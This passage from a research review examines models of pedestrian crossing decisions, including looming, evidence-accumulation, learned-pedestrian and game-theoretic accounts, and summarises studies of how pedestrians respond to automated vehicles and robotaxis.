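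Visual noise is another possible cause of the speed effect. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) describes a simulated pedestrian whose view of the car is slightly blurred. For the same time gap, its estimates of arrival time varied more when the car was slower. When a collision is penalized far more than a wait, caution is the better response to an uncertain estimate, so this pedestrian accepted more gaps in front of faster cars.

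*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) compared the two ideas. A simulated pedestrian that avoided looming but had no visual noise responded to the time gap and not to speed. Adding visual noise produced the speed effect, and the version with both looming avoidance and visual noise came closest to the human data. Tian and colleagues used looming to predict choices directly, while here it is one of several things the simulated pedestrian tries to avoid, so this result does not refute theirs. But it does mean that a good fit with looming is not enough to show that looming causes the speed effect.

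All these tests used a car that either kept its speed or yielded in a simplified way. Tian and colleagues note that looming alone may not give a pedestrian enough information when a car is braking. *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, by Tian, Wei and colleagues, develops the perceptual approach further for yielding cars. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* applies it to a stream of vehicles, where pedestrians compare the visual risk of the gap in front of them with that of the surrounding traffic.

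### Training older people to use looming

Older people are less sensitive to looming, the growth of an approaching object's image. If looming guides crossing decisions, training older people to use it should help. Sato and Higuchi (2025), in *Enhancing collision prediction in older adults via perceptual training in virtual reality*, tried this with 20 people whose average age was 71.

Half of the participants spent about an hour in a headset watching a yellow cylinder approach head-on against a black background, so that its growing image was the only cue. They pressed a button when they thought it was 1, 3 or 5 s away and then saw their error. The other half spent the hour practising intercepting a moving target.

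The group that had watched the cylinder improved more at interception, even though the other group had practised that task. However, neither their sensitivity to image growth nor their road-crossing decisions improved significantly. The crossing test was demanding because participants had to walk across a virtual street and pick the one gap long enough for their own walking speed.

The experiment had ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The sensitivity test used targets moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s, whereas the training used 7 to 16 m/s, so the test might not have detected an improvement specific to traffic speeds. For now, there is evidence that this training improves collision prediction, but not that it makes older people safer when crossing the road.

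### Evidence that builds up over time

The looming model gives the probability that someone crosses, but not when they step out. Evidence-accumulation models, also known as drift-diffusion models, predict both. Psychologists developed them for laboratory tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving.

Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, adapted the idea to a pedestrian watching a car:

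1. At every instant, the model takes the car's apparent time to arrival, which is its distance divided by its current speed.
2. It adjusts this time for the car's distance, for any braking and for any signal the car gives.
3. If the adjusted time is above a threshold, evidence in favour of crossing builds up. If it is below the threshold, the evidence drains away.
4. Random noise pushes the evidence up and down, and evidence gathered earlier gradually fades.
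5. When the evidence reaches a fixed level, the pedestrian steps out.

In symbols, with A for the evidence:

change in A per second = arctan(m × (adjusted time − threshold)) − α × A + noise

The arctan limits how fast evidence can build up. Without it, the evidence would jump when a car stopped, because the car's apparent time to arrival would become infinite.

The fitted model makes a large adjustment for distance. For a car at constant speed, the adjusted time is a weighted average of the apparent time to arrival (one quarter) and the time the car would need to arrive at 50 km/h (three quarters). A car 4.6 s away therefore has an adjusted time of 4.6 s at 50 km/h, but only 2.9 s at 25 km/h.

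With the other fitted values (m = 0.59, α = 1.84, threshold = 1.64 s), evidence would level off at 0.57 for the faster car and 0.34 for the slower one if nothing changed. The pedestrian steps out when evidence reaches 0.84, so random fluctuations have to make up the difference. They do so sooner and more often for the faster car, again producing the speed effect.

As the car comes nearer, the input falls and then turns negative, so few people set off. Once the car has passed, the input jumps to its maximum and most of those still waiting start to cross. The model therefore produces two clusters of starting times, one before the car passes and one after, as human pedestrians do.

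Pekkanen and colleagues fitted the model to 20 people in headsets at a virtual zebra crossing. A car appeared 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 s away at 25 or 50 km/h and either kept its speed or braked to a stop, and participants pressed a button to cross. The model's mean starting times were off by an average of 0.22 s when the car kept its speed and 0.47 s when it yielded. People started earlier in front of a braking car than its increasing time to arrival would explain, which suggests they responded to the braking itself.

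A second experiment, in which 40 people walked between two cars in a projection room, was a harder test. Pekkanen and colleagues kept nearly all the values from the headset study. They re-estimated only the point at which a pedestrian treats the first car as having passed, because some participants stepped out before its rear had cleared the line. They also added a term for a signal. The typical error for yielding cars without a signal was 0.44 s, about the same as before.

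The model was less accurate on the spread of starting times, which it overestimated, and it exaggerated the effect of distance in 3 s gaps. The set-up matches the one Tian and colleagues analysed so closely that the two data sets probably overlap. If so, the looming model and the accumulation model are partly based on data from the same people.

In some trials, the second car flashed its headlights as it began to brake. In the fitted model, the flashes had the same effect as 0.94 s of extra time to arrival. Nobody had told participants what the flashes meant, but British drivers commonly flash their lights to give way, so a newly invented signal might well have less effect.

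Giles, Markkula and colleagues (2019) compared three models in *At the Zebra Crossing*, an earlier analysis of the headset experiment, to test whether a crossing decision has separate parts. The most elaborate model had one accumulator for "I can get across in time" and another for "the car is stopping", both feeding a third that triggered the step. It fitted worst, with an Akaike score of 1921, against 1774 for a single accumulator and 1756 for two in sequence. The fitting procedure gave different answers on different runs, so the scores are weak evidence about how people decide.

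Giles and colleagues also reported three clusters of starting times when a car slowed to 5 km/h without stopping. Pekkanen and colleagues later discarded those trials because a programming error had corrupted some of the data.

In *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024) asked 135 online participants to press one key to cross and another to wait, so that they could time both decisions. They compared models in which the car's motion determines how evidence builds up with models fitted separately to each combination of speed and arrival time.

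The separate fits needed many more parameters, but some still scored better after a penalty for the extra parameters. The build-up of evidence varied with the car's motion roughly as earlier models assumed, but Theisen and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found the right formula for it. Their results also suggest that people gather a burst of evidence when they first see how far away the car is.

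Researchers have begun to use these models to study distraction. In *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, Ma, Yan and Ma (2026) applied them to people crossing under mental load and checked the models' validity against recordings of brain activity.

### A simulated pedestrian that learns to cross

The models so far describe choices that people have already made. In computational rationality, the researcher instead specifies what people can see, how quickly they can move and what they care about, and a computer works out the best behaviour within those limits. If the result resembles human behaviour, the limits may explain why people behave as they do.

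The noisy-vision models described above belong to this approach. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) added time pressure and the effort of walking, so the model could also predict how fast people cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to roads with several lanes and many vehicles.

The simulated pedestrian perceives at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 m, and its distance measurements are noisy. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining successive noisy measurements, turns them into running estimates of each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 s, the pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect after a random delay averaging 0.35 s.

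It learned by trial and error in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, where a scoring system defined success:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Progress across the road | up to +5 |
| Being hit | −120 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle | −3 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |

With these numbers, the simulated pedestrian would take risks that no ordinary pedestrian would accept. Waiting 10 s loses 2 points directly, and the training also discounts future points by 1 per cent per step. If a step is one 0.3 s decision, reaching the other side 10 s later is worth about 29 points instead of 40. The simulated pedestrian would therefore score higher by crossing now than by waiting 10 s for a perfectly safe gap, as long as the chance of being hit was below about 8 per cent.

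Wang and colleagues tested ten behaviours known from human pedestrians. For those that depend on traffic density they ran 6,000 simulated crossings and sorted them into three levels of density:

| Behaviour | Result in simulation | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts longer time gaps more often | Yes | Curves from an experiment |
| Accepts more gaps before faster cars at equal arrival time | Yes | Curves from an experiment |
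| Starts earlier when a yielding car approaches more slowly | Yes | Curves from an experiment |
| Starts earlier when a yielding car stops farther away | Yes | Curves from an experiment |
| Hesitates more in denser traffic | Odds × 11.7 per level | Direction only |
| Grows impatient | Eventually accepts a gap it first refused | Direction only |
| Turns back more in denser traffic | Odds × 2.8 per level | Direction only |
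| Runs or steps back more in denser traffic | Odds × 1.1 (run) and × 2.3 (back) per level | Direction only |
| Crosses lane by lane more in denser traffic | Odds × 2.3 per level | Direction only |
| Crosses in one go more in light traffic | Follows from the row above | Direction only |

The model and the human data match mostly in direction. Even where human curves were available, the exact starting times differed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to different starting positions and less steady vehicle speeds. The human curves use the same arrival times and stopping distances as the headset experiment by Giles and colleagues, so this comparison probably also relies on data from the same 20 people.

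Some of the tests are weaker than they appear in the table. To test for impatience, Wang and colleagues presented the same gap repeatedly and showed that the cumulative probability of acceptance rose with waiting time, but it would have risen even without impatience. A pedestrian with a constant 10 per cent chance of accepting each gap has a 27 per cent chance of accepting one by the third. To demonstrate impatience, they would need to show that the chance of accepting the next gap rises as pedestrians wait.

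The density results have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues measured density by counting the vehicles that passed near the crossing during each episode. Pedestrians who hesitate stay longer, so more vehicles pass and the measured density rises. The elevenfold increase in the odds of hesitating therefore probably overstates the effect of traffic density.

In 10,000 episodes, the simulated pedestrian crossed within a minute in 82.3 per cent, failed to cross in 10.2 per cent and was hit in 7.5 per cent. CARLA's built-in pedestrian was hit in 23.3 per cent of runs. The new model's collision rate rose to 9.5 per cent on an unfamiliar map, then fell to 8.2 per cent after further training there.

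All these rates are far above those of real streets. One reason is that Wang and colleagues stopped vehicles from yielding to pedestrians, so that the model could not learn to rely on it. The scoring system is probably another. The figures cannot serve as estimates of human risk, which matters for anyone who wants to use modelled pedestrians in safety tests.

Noisy vision, delayed movement and this set of rewards are together enough for the model to produce many familiar patterns. The model does not show that all three are necessary, because Wang and colleagues did not remove the limits on vision and movement one at a time to see which behaviour each produced.

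### Sound and automation

None of these models has an input for sound. Electric cars make little noise at low speed, so a pedestrian may notice one later than a petrol car. The models cannot represent this delay because they start once the pedestrian is watching the vehicle. In the headset experiment, for example, the car appeared only when the participant turned to look for it.

These models also have no term for whether a person is driving. The looming model by Tian and colleagues uses only a vehicle's size, position and speed, so it predicts the same choice in front of a robotaxi and a human-driven car of the same shape. Ye and colleagues describe the two cars in Tian and colleagues' experiment as a platoon of automated vehicles, but Tian and colleagues do not report telling participants that the cars were automated.

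The signal term in the accumulation model could represent an external display on an automated vehicle, but Pekkanen and colleagues estimated it from flashing headlights, which human drivers also use. The model could also represent a belief that automated cars always stop by lowering the threshold, but nobody has estimated by how much.

The model by Wang and colleagues could learn such a belief from experience. When they retrained it in sparser, slower traffic where vehicles yielded more readily, its simulated pedestrians walked more steadily and ran or stepped back less often. The model would presumably adapt in the same way to a city full of cautious robotaxis. In mixed traffic, however, it could not distinguish a robotaxi from other cars by appearance, because its inputs describe only how vehicles move.

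## If the car always yields: strategic models of crossing

Perceptual models treat the approaching car as a moving object and leave out what it will do if someone steps in front of it. Strategic models include that response by treating a crossing as a game in which each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. They predict that pedestrians will no longer wait for a gap once they know that automated vehicles always stop.

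### Chicken at the kerb

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, based this prediction on chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrated the pedestrian version with invented payoffs. Whoever goes first gains 1 point, and whoever gives way loses 1. In a collision, the car loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 1000.

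| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | car −1, pedestrian −1 | car −1, pedestrian +1 |
| Car drives on | car +1, pedestrian −1 | car −100, pedestrian −1000 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own choice alone. This game has two obvious equilibria. In one, the pedestrian walks and the car yields, because yielding loses it 1 and driving on would lose it 100. In the other, the car drives on and the pedestrian waits, because walking would be worse. The table does not determine which equilibrium people will settle on. According to *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), it is the second on most streets today. Pedestrians give way even where they have priority, the paper argues, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or inattentive.

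There is also a third equilibrium, in which both sides leave their choice to chance. If the car yields with probability p, walking and waiting are equally good for the pedestrian when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1000 = −1

which gives p = 999 ÷ 1001, or 99.8 per cent. The same calculation for the car shows that the pedestrian walks in about 2 per cent of encounters. Both sides then hold back 98 per cent of the time, and they collide about once in 25,000 encounters.

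The figure of 99.8 per cent is also the level of trust at which a pedestrian should start walking. A driver who overlooks one pedestrian in 200 falls short of it, so people wait. If the car's software makes it yield every time, the bottom row of the table disappears and the pedestrian chooses between −1 and +1. The gap then only has to leave the car room to brake, so the critical gap in the logit models would shrink to the time the car needs to stop.

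A car that always yields loses the game of chicken with pedestrians because it will never drive on when someone steps out. Millard-Ball notes that a good way to win is to behave like someone who prefers death to losing, which a cautious automated car cannot do. He imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross wherever they like and cars barely move. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could accept the change and pedestrianise those streets.

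The argument holds only if pedestrians are almost certain that the car will stop, so a reputation for usually stopping would not be enough. If a collision loses the pedestrian a million points instead of a thousand, which is arguably closer to how people value their lives against a few seconds, the confidence required rises from 99.8 to 99.9998 per cent.

### Restoring the threat

Roboticists call the resulting standstill the freezing robot problem. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) proposed a solution called Sequential Chicken, a model that splits the single decision into many small ones.

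A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point along two lines of squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both lose time by arriving later, and they crash if both are in their last two squares, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time. Neither can steer, signal or stop. The solution works backwards from the end, so that each choice accounts for the best play that would follow it.

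If both players are three squares away and both go fast, they crash at once. If both go slow, they end up two squares away, and any further move brings them into the crash zone together. They avoid a crash only if they choose different speeds, and since they cannot agree who should slow down, each can do no better than toss a coin. Working backwards from this position shows that even players who care only about avoiding a crash have a 1 in 3 chance of crashing from four squares away, 1 in 5 from five and 1 in 55 from ten.

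When time matters too, players seldom slow down early on. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a solution in which the probability of yielding rises towards one half as the two players approach each other. Once one slows and the other does not, the contest ends and the faster one goes first.

Fox and colleagues conclude that, when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both sides includes some chance of a collision. Part of that risk comes from the model's rule that neither side can stop, although real cars and pedestrians can. The argument about incentives does not depend on that rule, because a vehicle that always yields will lose every contest. With the payoffs in the table, waiting would become the pedestrian's better choice if the car drove on in slightly more than 2 of every 1000 encounters. With a crash penalty of a million,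 2 in a million would be enough. But pedestrians probably could not tell a car that drives on twice in a million encounters from one that always yields.

The models differ on who yields when a crash hurts one side more. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, report that the weaker side yields more often. Soni and Fox write that the pedestrian's yielding stays the same and the vehicle's falls. In the third equilibrium of the one-shot table, raising the pedestrian's crash cost makes the car yield more. Predictions about who yields therefore depend heavily on how the modeller sets up the game.

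Building in such a threat would mean writing software that sometimes drives at a person who may not move. Camara and Fox, who helped develop the model, call this undesirable and unethical. They argue that if someone died, a court might regard the programming decision as premeditation and the death as murder rather than an accident. At the rate calculated above, one collision per 25,000 encounters, a fleet that met 25,000 pedestrians a day would also hit about one a day.

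Their alternative is to replace a rare, severe penalty with a mild, frequent one. A vehicle could sound its horn, spray water or come close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. People generally keep strangers more than about 1.2 m away, so a vehicle can penalize pedestrians without touching them. According to Camara and Fox, it is unclear whether deliberately causing even this much discomfort is legal. Driving close to people on purpose also leaves less room for error if the software wrongly predicts what they will do.

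### People against a vehicle that plays the game

In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) put participants wearing headsets in front of a virtual car that ran Sequential Chicken. The car started 40 m from the crossing point at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h but never stop. Participants started about 4 m away, so at a walking speed of 1 m/s they would have arrived at nearly the same time as the car.

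| Experiment | People | Vehicle and setting | Slowest speed | Crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Car on a road | 15 km/h | 6 of 55 trials |
| 2 | 9 | Car on a road | 15 km/h | 12 of 130 trials |
| 3 | 6 | Small pod on a park path | 4 km/h | 30 of 88 trials |

Most people slowed down soon after they saw the vehicle, well before the model predicted they would. Camara and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the third experiment to the lower speed, but the vehicle was also smaller and the path narrower. Nobody had told the participants that the vehicle was automated, and it did not always yield, so the results do not test Millard-Ball's prediction. They show that people mostly give way to a vehicle that might keep going, which bears on the other half of the argument.

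The model can also be fitted to such choices to estimate how many seconds people would give up to avoid a crash. Camara and colleagues report that avoiding a crash was worth 330 times as much as saving 0.02 s, which would mean people would give up only 6.6 s to avoid one. But their best estimate for the value of time was zero, and the data could not distinguish a ratio of 330 from an infinite one. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and Merat, 2019), an earlier headset report, gave a ratio of about 8. These estimates are too unstable to use in the software of a real car.

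Soni and Fox were the first to try the game with a real automated vehicle, a one-seat pod limited to 0.2 m/s. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times, placing a foot on every floor tile so that they walked slowly too. An experimenter sat in the pod holding down a switch that would stop it when released. Participants yielded more often as the distance shrank from 4 m to 1 m, much as the model predicts. Below 1 m, the model predicts yielding about half the time, but nearly everyone yielded. The pedestrian won 57 per cent of the contests, but this figure is not very informative because the experimenter kept moving the pod's starting point to make the contests close.

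The fitted penalty for a crash was 3 s. This makes sense for a very slow vehicle with someone on board ready to stop it, though it would be absurdly low as a valuation of being run over. In three cases the experimenter had to make an emergency stop. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They crossed more aggressively because they knew someone would stop the vehicle, which is the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted.

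### Do pedestrians know that the car will stop?

Pedestrians can only exploit an automated car if they recognise it. According to The Drive, Millard-Ball acknowledges that while automated cars are still being introduced, people may be unable to tell them from human-driven ones and may wait to be sure. Today's robotaxis are easier to recognise because of their conspicuous roof sensors, but it would be harder to tell whether a car was driving itself if manufacturers hid the sensors or if many private cars could drive themselves some of the time.

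Pedestrians who recognise an automated car must also trust it to stop before they will step out in front of it. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides and found that pedestrians kept well clear, apparently unsure whether the car would slow down. That is one passenger's impression from an early stage, and trust can change as people meet more of these vehicles. Camara and colleagues cite a trial of automated minibuses in which people, after some days of watching the minibuses stop, deliberately stepped in front of them about once every three hours.

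Şahin and colleagues tested how people cross when they have no doubt that cars will yield. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 36 participants with an average age of 25 delivered virtual pizzas across a 12 m street. Cars came in two waves about 3 s apart, which is far too short a gap to walk across, so anyone who set off between the waves was relying on the next car to stop.

Automated cars always stopped, and participants knew this from the instructions and practice runs. Human-driven cars stopped only if the participant gestured to the driver, and then only half the time. Participants earned one point for a delivery and another if it was on time. They believed that points would affect their pay and that being run over would end the game.

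In the statistical model, the probability of crossing was 73 per cent in front of an automated car and 26 per cent in front of a human-driven one. The 26 per cent figure excludes people who gestured and crossed once the driver gave way. The difference is much smaller when they are included, as participants crossed in 71 per cent of trials with an automated car and 57 per cent with a human-driven one.

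Şahin and colleagues then compared the two types of car at equal risk and found almost no difference, 71 against 72 per cent. They conclude that people respond to the risk of a crash and not to automation itself. This is plausible and fits the evidence that pedestrians mostly watch how a vehicle moves. But they selected the trials with human drivers partly by what participants had done in them. They left out early crossings, as well as refusals to cross where the driver would have ignored a gesture. Because of this selection, the similar percentages are weak evidence that automation makes no difference.

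Participants waited in 29 per cent of the trials with an automated car, even though the car was guaranteed to stop. In half of the conditions the deadline was loose enough that they could wait without penalty, and in some conditions a police officer was watching.

### Law and habit

The payoff table includes only time and injury, while real pedestrians may also face a fine or disapproval. Şahin and colleagues varied who else was at the virtual kerb:

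| Company | Probability of crossing, both car types |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% |
| Police officer | 16% |
| Mother and child, waiting | 39% |
| Another pedestrian, walking out | 74% |

The officer had a large effect even though crossing was not illegal in the game. Officers stopped participants half of the times they tried to cross, and a stopped participant earned nothing for that delivery. This was in effect a fine in a game played for points, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real street where police seldom look at pedestrians. The result does show that a penalty can offset the advantage of a car that always stops. The officer's effect did not differ significantly between the two types of car.

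The mother and child made no difference overall, although most participants said they would follow the rules in front of children in real traffic. The result for the other pedestrian is harder to interpret because this character stopped the oncoming cars, so participants who followed were taking advantage of the stopped traffic, whatever they thought of the social norm.

### When the car cannot stop

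Millard-Ball's prediction applies only where sight lines and speeds leave the car enough room to stop. A car programmed to always try to yield will still hit someone who appears too close in front of it.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a student near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between two stationary vehicles. The Waymo was approaching at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before hitting her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo put the impact speed at under 6 mph and described the injuries as minor.

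The physical limits of braking therefore create some of the threat that Fox and colleagues wanted to program. A pedestrian who understands these limits has good reason to refuse very short gaps in front of any car, even one programmed always to yield. The deterrent is weakest at low speed, where a car can stop within a few metres, so slow shuttles in pedestrian areas are the most exposed to people stepping out in front of them.

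### Robotaxis on the street

The premise that automated cars always yield is doubtful. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and, within a week, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop. Fowler took one step off the kerb and stood still. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs of intent, such as forward movement, and consider the speed and proximity of other vehicles. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

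Videos of one man at one crosswalk cannot establish how often Waymo cars yield. He stepped out and then stopped, which is a mixed signal, and the videos do not show what the cars would have done if he had kept walking. They do show that a pedestrian could not count on the cars to yield just because he had stepped off the kerb. A car that drives on when a pedestrian hesitates makes people less sure that cars will yield, whether or not its designers intended that.

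A year later, Waymo's product director Chris Ludwick told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company was making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian described a Waymo that began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Ludwick was talking about busy traffic in general, so his comments do not confirm that pedestrians had been exploiting the cars. They do suggest that a company will change its software when yielding causes too many problems, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction assumes that the software stays passive.

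Some people do exploit cars that yield. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a clip of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel. The car stopped, and he tried again. Hoodline (2026) lists San Francisco incidents in which people trapped passengers by blocking a robotaxi or covering its sensors, and each time the car stayed where it was. These stories show that stopping a robotaxi is easy and that a few people do it for amusement or to intimidate. They don't show how often this happens, and none of these people was trying to cross a road faster, which is the motive in Millard-Ball's model.

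The best measurements so far come from drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 lane changes in front of its cars with 3172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap that drivers moved into was 7.6 m in front of a Waymo and 9.6 m in front of a human driver, and a similar difference remained among cases with similar speeds. However, 9 per cent of the gaps in front of Waymo cars were under 5 m, compared with 14 per cent in front of human-driven cars. Drivers may be counting on the Waymo to make room, but it also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which changes the gaps available to them. Measurements of accepted gaps at the kerb have the same problem. Drivers also risk far less than pedestrians if they misjudge a gap.

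## Virtual-reality experiments with automated vehicles

On real streets, robotaxis and human-driven cars leave different gaps, which makes it hard to tell whether automation itself affects the gaps people accept. In virtual reality, an experimenter can present the same gap in front of cars with and without a driver.

Few virtual-reality experiments have compared how pedestrians respond to automated and human-driven vehicles. All 31 headset experiments that Tran and colleagues reviewed had fully automated vehicles, but only three also had human-driven ones. Eighteen compared automated vehicles with and without an external display. Researchers have studied how an automated vehicle should signal more than whether pedestrians treat it differently from a human-driven one. The existing comparisons have conflicting results, even on the direction of the effect.

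### Two recent comparisons

Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, used data from 249 people in Newcastle, England, and 109 in Toronto. Each participant wore a headset and crossed a simulated two-lane road in 12 to 24 sessions of 60 s each. The analysis compares sessions with only automated vehicles to sessions with only human-driven ones.

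It concerns how close people came to being hit, not which gaps they accepted. For each session, Al-Haideri and colleagues picked out the most critical moment and described it by two times. One was either the time to a predicted collision or the time until the later of the two, pedestrian or vehicle, would reach the point where their paths cross. The other was the distance between them divided by the speed at which it was shrinking. A statistical procedure then sorted the sessions into four to six groups with similar values. The table gives the share of sessions that fell into the two groups with the shortest times:

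| City and first measure | Automated traffic | Human-driven traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, time to collision | 44.9% of 445 | 31.8% of 242 |
| Newcastle, later arrival | 42.9% of 1141 | 28.3% of 569 |
| Toronto, time to collision | 28.8% of 607 | 26.4% of 584 |
| Toronto, later arrival | 23.1% of 445 | 21.8% of 458 |

People had more close encounters with automated vehicles in Newcastle, but there was no clear difference in Toronto. The groups are defined relative to each city, so a session in the top two groups involved close encounters by local standards but was not necessarily dangerous.

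Al-Haideri and colleagues suggest that people in Newcastle misread the automated vehicles or felt less certain about them. Greater trust would explain the result equally well, because people who trust a car to stop will step out closer to it. Some of the automated vehicles also had an external display, which the human-driven ones lacked, so the display may account for part of the difference. The confidence intervals are hard to interpret because they treat sessions by the same person as independent, which makes them too narrow, while the method for combining the two groups' intervals makes them too wide.

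KC, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of Pedestrians’ crossing behaviors and trust*, found nearly the reverse of the Newcastle result. In their virtual-reality experiment, 56 adults made 336 crossings of fast main roads. With automated vehicles, they waited less at the kerb and on the central median, had longer safety margins and had fewer collisions.

Pedestrians who wait less usually take shorter gaps and so have shorter safety margins. In front of the automated vehicles, however, waits were shorter and margins were longer. People may have walked faster, since their overall crossing times were shorter, or the vehicles may have given them more room. If the vehicles gave more room, the result reflects how the experimenters programmed them rather than how people respond to the absence of a driver.

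### Changing the vehicle but not the gap

Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019), in *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, came closer to isolating the effect of the vehicle. They filmed a campus road in Delft with a 360-degree camera, once with a 2001 Volvo approaching and once with a WEpod, a small automated shuttle with a steward. Fifty-five people aged 21 to 37 watched the clips in a smartphone-based headset.

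The vehicle approached at 10 or 20 km/h, and the clip ended 2 or 4 s before the vehicle would have reached the crossing. Participants then said aloud whether they would cross. Some clips had a zebra crossing, and in some the shuttle carried a green or red sign on its front window.

Participants said yes in 55.2 per cent of trials with the Volvo and 54.6 per cent with the shuttle when it had no sign. Dividing each coefficient in the fitted logit by the effect of one extra second gives the change in gap that would have had the same effect:

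| Factor | Odds of "yes" multiplied by | Equivalent change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle instead of Volvo | 0.98 | 0.0 s |
| Zebra crossing | 2.44 | +1.5 s |
| Green sign on shuttle | 2.08 | +1.2 s |
| Red sign on shuttle | 0.65 | −0.7 s |
| Participant recognised the shuttle as automated | 0.53 | −1.0 s |

The confidence interval for vehicle type extends about 0.4 s in either direction, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The effects in the other rows look large partly because an extra second of gap raised the odds of a yes by an unusually small factor, about 1.8, compared with 7.22 in the meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues.

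The greater caution in the last row probably reflects a difference between the people who recognised the shuttle and those who did not, rather than a reaction to automation. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no significant interaction between recognising the shuttle and vehicle type, so the 32 people who recognised it were apparently more cautious in front of the Volvo as well. They also reported more trust in automated vehicles than the others did, 5.1 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale.

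The shuttle also differed from the Volvo in size and shape. If its bulk made pedestrians more cautious while its automation reassured them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Chen and colleagues, whose experiment Tran and colleagues review, asked 48 people in headsets to find a safe gap in traffic that never yielded. Roof sensors helped distinguish the automated vehicles from the human-driven ones. The experimenters also tested lights that used three colours, like a traffic signal, to show whether it was safe to cross at that moment.

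People rejected short gaps about equally often in front of automated and ordinary vehicles, but they accepted long gaps more readily in front of automated ones. The lights may explain this, because they would have encouraged people to cross when the gap was long. Chen and colleagues concluded that pedestrians mostly use the same strategy they already use with ordinary cars.

### A longer wait that appears in only one model

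*Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2020) concludes that people wait longer before crossing in automated traffic. The analysis covers 113 adults in the Toronto area, who wore headsets, stood at a marked crossing and started to cross when they felt comfortable. Traffic was human-driven, automated or mixed, with speed limits of 30 to 50 km/h and minimum gaps of 1 to 2 s. Participants learned beforehand to recognise the automated cars by their empty driver's seat and box-shaped roof sensor. Both automated and human-driven cars braked for anyone who stepped out.

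The average waits barely support the conclusion. People waited 4.0 s in automated traffic, 3.8 s in human-driven traffic and 4.6 s in mixed traffic, and the wait in automated traffic did not differ significantly from either of the others. A standard survival model, which estimates how conditions change a person's chance of starting to cross at each moment, also showed no effect of automation.

Kalatian and Farooq found the effect only when they replaced part of that model with a neural network. With the network, they estimated that automated traffic lowered the chance of setting off at any given moment by about a third, and mixed traffic by about two fifths. The network fitted the data somewhat better. Given two crossings, it correctly predicted which person would set off first 62 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the standard model and 50 per cent for guessing.

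Kalatian and Farooq treated an effect as interpretable if it was fairly uniform across trials. This measures consistency within one fitted network, not whether another sample of people would produce the same result. Also, only a few dozen of the 2291 trials seem to have had purely human-driven traffic, since the p-value for the difference between 4.0 and 3.8 s implies a standard error of about 0.6 s.

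They also discarded every crossing with a safety margin below 1.5 s because they wanted to study safe crossings. If automation encouraged some people to take risks, this exclusion would have removed much of the evidence.

### Why the findings differ

Knowing that a car is automated can affect a pedestrian's decision to cross only by changing what they expect the car to do, because it doesn't change what they can see of the gap. The experiments gave participants very different reasons to expect the car to yield.

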